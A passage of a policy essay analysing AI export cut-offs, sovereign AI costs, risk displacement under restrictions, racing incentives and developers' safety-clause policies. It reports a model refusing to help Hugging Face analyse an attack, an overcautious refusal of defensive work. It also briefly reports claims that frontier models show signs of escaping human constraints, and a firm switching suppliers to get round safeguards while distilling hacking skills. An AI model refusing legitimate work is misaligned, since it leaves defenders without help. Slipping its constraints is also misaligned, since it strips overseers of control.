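Some Americans expect the order to speed up this shift. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that much of the world would now lean, at least slightly, towards Chinese open-weight models. James Lewis, writing for the American think tank CEPA, says European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. But he names none, and the June spending data show buyers staying with American models for their most valuable work. The same week Khan spoke, the State Department announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration backing its own AI partnership. A minister from the United Arab Emirates, one of the partners, thought it was too early to judge the order's effect.

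Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that buyers contract with at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and store an open-weight model locally. They also want organisations to rehearse switching regularly and to ask for notice and transition periods in their contracts. They say many organisations already do something similar because prices and models change so often. They do not say how many contracts buyers rewrote after June.

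### What a dependent country can afford

"Sovereign AI" can mean anything from training a frontier model to running someone else's model domestically. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training one leading model in late 2027 at $1 billion to $3 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion, and a country that wants to keep up has to spend more every year. They conclude that no country other than the United States and China is on a credible path to doing this independently.

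Running a capable model under national control is much cheaper. Computing facilities for sensitive government work and essential services would cost an estimated tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a body of experts to test models costs tens of millions a year. These figures are rough, and a country that wants to run the largest open-weight models for many users will need to spend at the upper end.

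The headline sums are much larger, but they mix plans with completed work. This table separates the two, using Woodward and Rogoyski's figures:

| | Planned | Reported as spent or built | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Data-centre campus of 5 gigawatts | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion | No figure given | American technology and rules |
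| European Union | €200 billion, including four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | No figure given | Imported chips |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | Public computing up about tenfold in a year | American frontier models |

Even if the EU builds all five sites, their 500,000 chips will be slightly fewer than Musk's company already has at Colossus 2 alone. The Emirates have spent the most, yet they had to accept limits on co-operation with China to get American chips. About 70% of the national projects tracked by CNAS have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Much of this spending therefore leaves foreign suppliers able to cut off chips or cloud services instead of the model.

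A modest national system could keep a government working through a cut-off. Sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first often don't require the best model. But the country would be less protected against attackers who had better models than its defenders. It would also depend on foreign developers for the next version of its open-weight model, which Sharma considers the more lasting form of dependence.

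### Is a switch strongest when nobody uses it?

One view is that a supplier should hold its power to shut off systems in reserve, because each shutoff pushes customers to look for alternatives, and they look harder if it happens again. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how countries at the centre of economic networks use that position to coerce others.

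But customers also pay to replace suppliers that could cut them off but never have, though a supplier's restraint slows the search for substitutes. American officials feared that Beijing could shut down Huawei's network equipment in a war. Sharma notes that no case of China using a Huawei back door, even for spying, has been publicly confirmed, yet the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks grew to $4.98 billion. Europe built its own navigation satellites, Galileo, partly because Washington could deny it GPS. In March 2025 Musk said that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but promised not to do so. Poland's foreign minister, whose government was paying for much of the service, replied that it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

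The opposing view is that the threat of a shutoff works only if it is sometimes carried out. Ukraine's concession in Jeddah gives this some support, since it came after the United States had cut the service. The June order also seems to have made American AI developers more willing to co-operate with the government, but it was a much weaker deterrent to misuse. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so customers learned that they might be cut off but not what they should avoid doing. Foreign customers could also do nothing to keep their access or win it back.

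Microsoft gave its reason and left the ministry's other services running, so other customers could see what might get them cut off. It still appears to have lost business. A supplier that wants the threat of a shutoff to discourage misuse probably has to accept some losses, but it can limit them by publishing its criteria and letting lawful users appeal. Woodward and Rogoyski ask Washington for similar measures, and for exemptions for allied defenders.

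Any such rules will mostly bind banks, ministries and allied armies, which sign contracts and stay with a supplier for years. An attacker who expects to lose access can keep a downloaded model ready. If shut-offs persuade more careful institutions to do the same, the supplier will also be unable to see or stop any misuse by them.

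## How does the number of suppliers decide whether risk falls or moves?

Customers and attackers alike can prepare for a shut-off only if another supplier offers an adequate substitute. If only one company has a dangerous capability, its refusal to sell may remove most of the danger, but if ten companies have it, the attacker may just use a different one. Counting companies can mislead, though, because one published open-weight model can serve more people than ten closed services.

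### When does a restriction backfire?

As a share of the harm that blocked users would have done, a restriction changes risk by L·k − 1, where L is again the leakage and k the relative danger of each displaced use. Here are three invented cases:

| Leakage (L) | Relative danger of each use (k) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | down 73% |
| 90% | 1.2 | up 8% |
| 30% | 1.2 | down 64% |

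In the first case, nearly everyone finds another supplier, but its model is much weaker, so most of the harm disappears. In the last, the substitute is more dangerous than the original, but the restriction still reduces risk because most blocked users never reach it. Risk rises only if k is greater than 1/L. At 90% leakage, a substitute 11% more dangerous than the original cancels the benefit, while at 30% leakage it would have to be more than three times as dangerous.

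A large capability gap lowers k, and weak safeguards on the substitute raise it. If a substitute does half as much damage per answered request but answers three times as many, k is 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives the wrong result when a task requires a minimum level of skill. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench in July 2026, so k for that task was close to zero no matter how many requests the model answered. GLM-5.3 raised k sharply a few weeks later, with no change in American policy.

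This calculation omits the loss of oversight that Gomes expects when blocked users move to unofficial channels. As a remedy, Gomes prefers to let model weights circulate widely while the chips record and verify what runs on them.

The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months, but neither this case nor the survey of employees measures leakage among attackers. The chip-based approach also misses compressed models, which people already run on ordinary computers that have no such checks.

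### From one supplier to many

When a **single supplier** has a capability, blocked users have to use a weaker model, steal the weights or find a reseller. Both L and k are low. Anthropic was close to being the single supplier of exploit-building capability when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its lead lasted less than five months. One company's decision can have a large effect while its lead lasts.

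With **a few closed suppliers**, a user whom one company refuses can try the next. Z.ai turned to another American company's model when Fable's safeguards spoiled its attempt to distil hacking skills. Protection against anyone willing to try every supplier is therefore only as strong as the most permissive company's safeguards. But closed suppliers can warn each other about the abusers they ban. A restriction that may do little against misuse when it applies to one supplier could do a lot if it applied to all of them.

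For most of 2026, the market had several closed suppliers and a lagging open-weight model. In such a market, the same restriction can lower risk for one task and raise it for another. Suppose attackers would do 100 units of harm with a restricted model, 40 through routine work such as phishing and 60 by building exploits. Leakage is 90% for both. The open-weight substitute has a k of 1.2 for routine work, because it refuses less, but only 0.1 for exploits. Under the restriction, routine work does 43.2 units of harm instead of 40, and exploits do 5.4 instead of 60. The total is about 49 units, so the restriction roughly halves the risk. If a new release then raises k to 1.2 for exploits too, the total becomes 108, slightly more than without the restriction.

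When a model has **near-equal open-weight rivals**, withholding it prevents only the harm from people who can't find or run another. That group may be large, as Commey's opportunists are, but it shrinks as hosting companies make open models easier to rent. Adding more suppliers hardly matters, because the first adequate open-weight release already gave everyone a model that its supplier can't withdraw.

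### How a small alternative weakens a dominant supplier

A dominant supplier can also use access as leverage. It can require a foreign bank or ministry to accept monitoring, for example, or to keep a model away from certain users. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, calculate how much leverage a dominant country has over a buyer abroad. Suppose the country controls a share ω of the buyer's foreign supply of some product and withholds it. The effective price of the buyer's whole basket of foreign supplies, allowing for what it can no longer get, rises by a factor of

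(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the buyer can replace one country's version of the product with another's. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for goods. Those values give the following increases:

| Share controlled (ω) | Financial services | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
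| 80% | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |

A buyer will refuse any demand that would hurt it more than losing access, so the loss from a cut-off limits what the supplier can demand. In finance, a supplier whose share falls from 90% to 80% loses a ninth of its market, but the price rise it can threaten falls by more than half. SUERF's *Geoeconomic pressure*, a summary of related research, reports that a fall from 95% to 85% sometimes reduces a supplier's power as much as a fall from 85% to 50%. The full formula also includes the buyer's domestic suppliers and how much the buyer spends on the product, and both can reduce the buyer's loss.

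Russia is the main example in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), a shorter article by the same three economists. After Western sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These were poor replacements for the Western financial system, but according to the article, they made the financial sanctions of 2022 less effective.

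According to the article, the same forces should affect AI, but nobody has given a value of σ for it. The four leading American developers received 95% of spending on Vercel's service in June, which looks like the top row of the table. Programmers replaced Fable 5 within days, which suggests a high σ for ordinary coding and much less leverage. But most of them seem to have moved to other American models, so the episode doesn't show how much harm losing all American models would do.

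The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve the buyer at unchanged prices. That is reasonable if one small country loses access, but it would be doubtful for closed models if half the world lost access at once, since Moonshot ran short of chips three days after releasing Kimi K3. The assumption is more plausible for models with published weights, because any hosting company with chips can run them.

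Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country can gain by committing to demand less of others, because fewer buyers then pay for an alternative. This gives some theoretical support for suppliers keeping the power to shut off a model in reserve.

### Does one developer's restraint slow the others?

When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for companies within one country. The companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but if any company loses control of its AI, all of them lose what they would have earned.

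| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| One common rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, not estimates of the real danger. The comparison between rows is more informative. Gan holds the total danger at any given speed constant as companies are added, so the rising risk comes entirely from faster racing. A racing company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and it gives up a chance at the prize if it waits. With three companies, a month's delay has to remove 33 times as much danger to be worthwhile for one racing company as it would under a common rule.

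Suppose one company now slows down. Its rivals' chances of winning improve, which has two opposite effects on them. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to slow down too. But if each had well under an even chance before, it may also gain more from every further month of lead. For a small step back from an even race, Gan shows that rivals slow down when

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize, B is what each surviving company earns whether or not it wins, and N is the number of companies. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up.

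With two companies, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and with five, more than fifteen times. One-sided restraint is therefore more likely to speed up rivals in a crowded market. In Gan's three-company example, the prize is exactly three times B, so a small amount of restraint has no effect on rivals. Greater restraint makes them slow down, but only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone.

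In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. The model also covers loss of control but not misuse, so a market full of open-weight models could make the race less intense and still help more criminals.

Withholding a model may make a race harder to slow for another reason. If a company keeps its best model secret, its rivals don't know how far behind they are. Gan cites Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who found that two companies have more trouble keeping to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities.

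### Can the suppliers agree?

If restraint works best when it binds every supplier, an agreement is the obvious solution. Suppose each supplier has a 95% chance of keeping to one for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 90% with two suppliers, 77% with five and 60% with ten. If one supplier breaks the agreement by releasing a model's weights openly, anyone can use that model from then on.

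The more strictly other suppliers limit sales, the more customers a supplier can win by continuing to sell. After reports in July 2026 that Beijing might restrict its best models, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) called this an opportunity for American companies to take the market. Jamison accepts limits on military uses and hostile governments but argues that blocking ordinary foreign customers only sends them to competitors. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the June cut-off of Fable 5. The nuclear suppliers resisted the temptation to sell what others withheld for a time because both superpowers feared the spread of the bomb more than they wanted the sales.

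China's draft rules are the best evidence of whether Beijing has begun to fear the spread of AI in that way. In July, officials discussed limits on overseas access with companies, and these could have covered even unreleased models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Mythos worried Beijing by showing how AI could aid cyberattacks, and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. Withholding an American model can therefore make a rival government more cautious about exports while its companies work harder on a substitute.

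谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the October draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep such tools from non-state groups and other malicious users. Western governments give much the same reason for restricting Mythos-class models.

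But the rules would exempt technology that is already public, and companies that publish AI technology as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted the awkward timing, since anyone could download GLM-5.3 while the ministry was consulting on a ban on malicious-code tools. The ministry's explanation doesn't make clear whether a general-purpose model that also builds exploits would count as such a tool. If it did, the next GLM model might need more than an automatic licence.

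Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires them to name the recipient, the country and the intended use. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this registration within days. The system gives Beijing a record of exports and a way to tighten control later, but it has not visibly stopped a release so far.

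In August, Webster expected Beijing to restrict open releases only if security risks that it could not otherwise reduce outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. He asked whether officials would tolerate the open release of a model as capable as Mythos. They did tolerate the release of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos in building exploits. Webster also suggests that officials may count on Americans encountering any extraordinary danger first, which would give China time to block its own next release. That plan depends on American developers disclosing what they find.

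Chinese companies might also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then published the weights of the top Qwen 3.8 model and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host it. A market can therefore move from open to closed models and back without any decision by the Chinese government.

Official Chinese language about AI danger became stronger in November. The country's economic planning agency promised safety standards throughout an AI system's life, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan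 of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no outlet as authoritative as Qiushi had used stronger language on existential risk.

After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel could help if a model escapes control, but neither country has promised to withhold anything. They also compete for influence elsewhere. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, model two dominant powers that each try to limit sales to their rival and press third countries to stop buying from it. If two such powers agreed to sell less to third countries,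 each would give up influence.

**American developers** have moved towards joint restraint too. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. The audits could make each model safer, though.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his call for a slowdown.

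Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. The charge has some merit, because a company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a new one. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mostly hold back whoever had the strongest model.

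Foreign rivals are a more serious problem. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, a single 90-day wait could use up three months of the four-to-seven-month lead in hacking that British testers measured. The loss would be smaller if the Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would have to wait too.

### "A rival will release it anyway"

Several developers have written this argument into their own safety rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clause that applied even if a rival was only about to cross the danger threshold. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful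 would set the pace.

OpenAI's rules, as revised in April 2025, allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. Google DeepMind offers some protections as recommendations to the industry, because they do little for society unless everyone adopts them. It says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

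The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards have drawbacks, as Hugging Face found when Claude refused to help it analyse an attack. If attackers already have an equally good tool, a filter that also stops defenders may do more harm than good. A developer also can't monitor customers who have left for a careless rival.

The objection to the clauses is that they may lead every developer to match the least careful one. Suppose three companies block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. If the first two match the third, all of them block 60%, although only one company chose that level. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would limit the fall by an unspecified amount. Anthropic's old wording could even have let two companies relax their safeguards because each expected the other to do so.

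A rival's release is too weak a trigger for a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards. After the release of GLM-5.3, a developer with such a clause could reasonably argue that an unprotected model nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. But if only 30% of the attackers whom a closed model refuses go on to use GLM-5.3, removing the closed model's filters would also help the other 70%. The developer would need evidence that the attackers it refuses switch to the rival's model before it could claim that its own safeguards no longer mattered. It could also commit in advance to restoring them if the rival tightened its own, so that the clause could raise standards as well as lower them.
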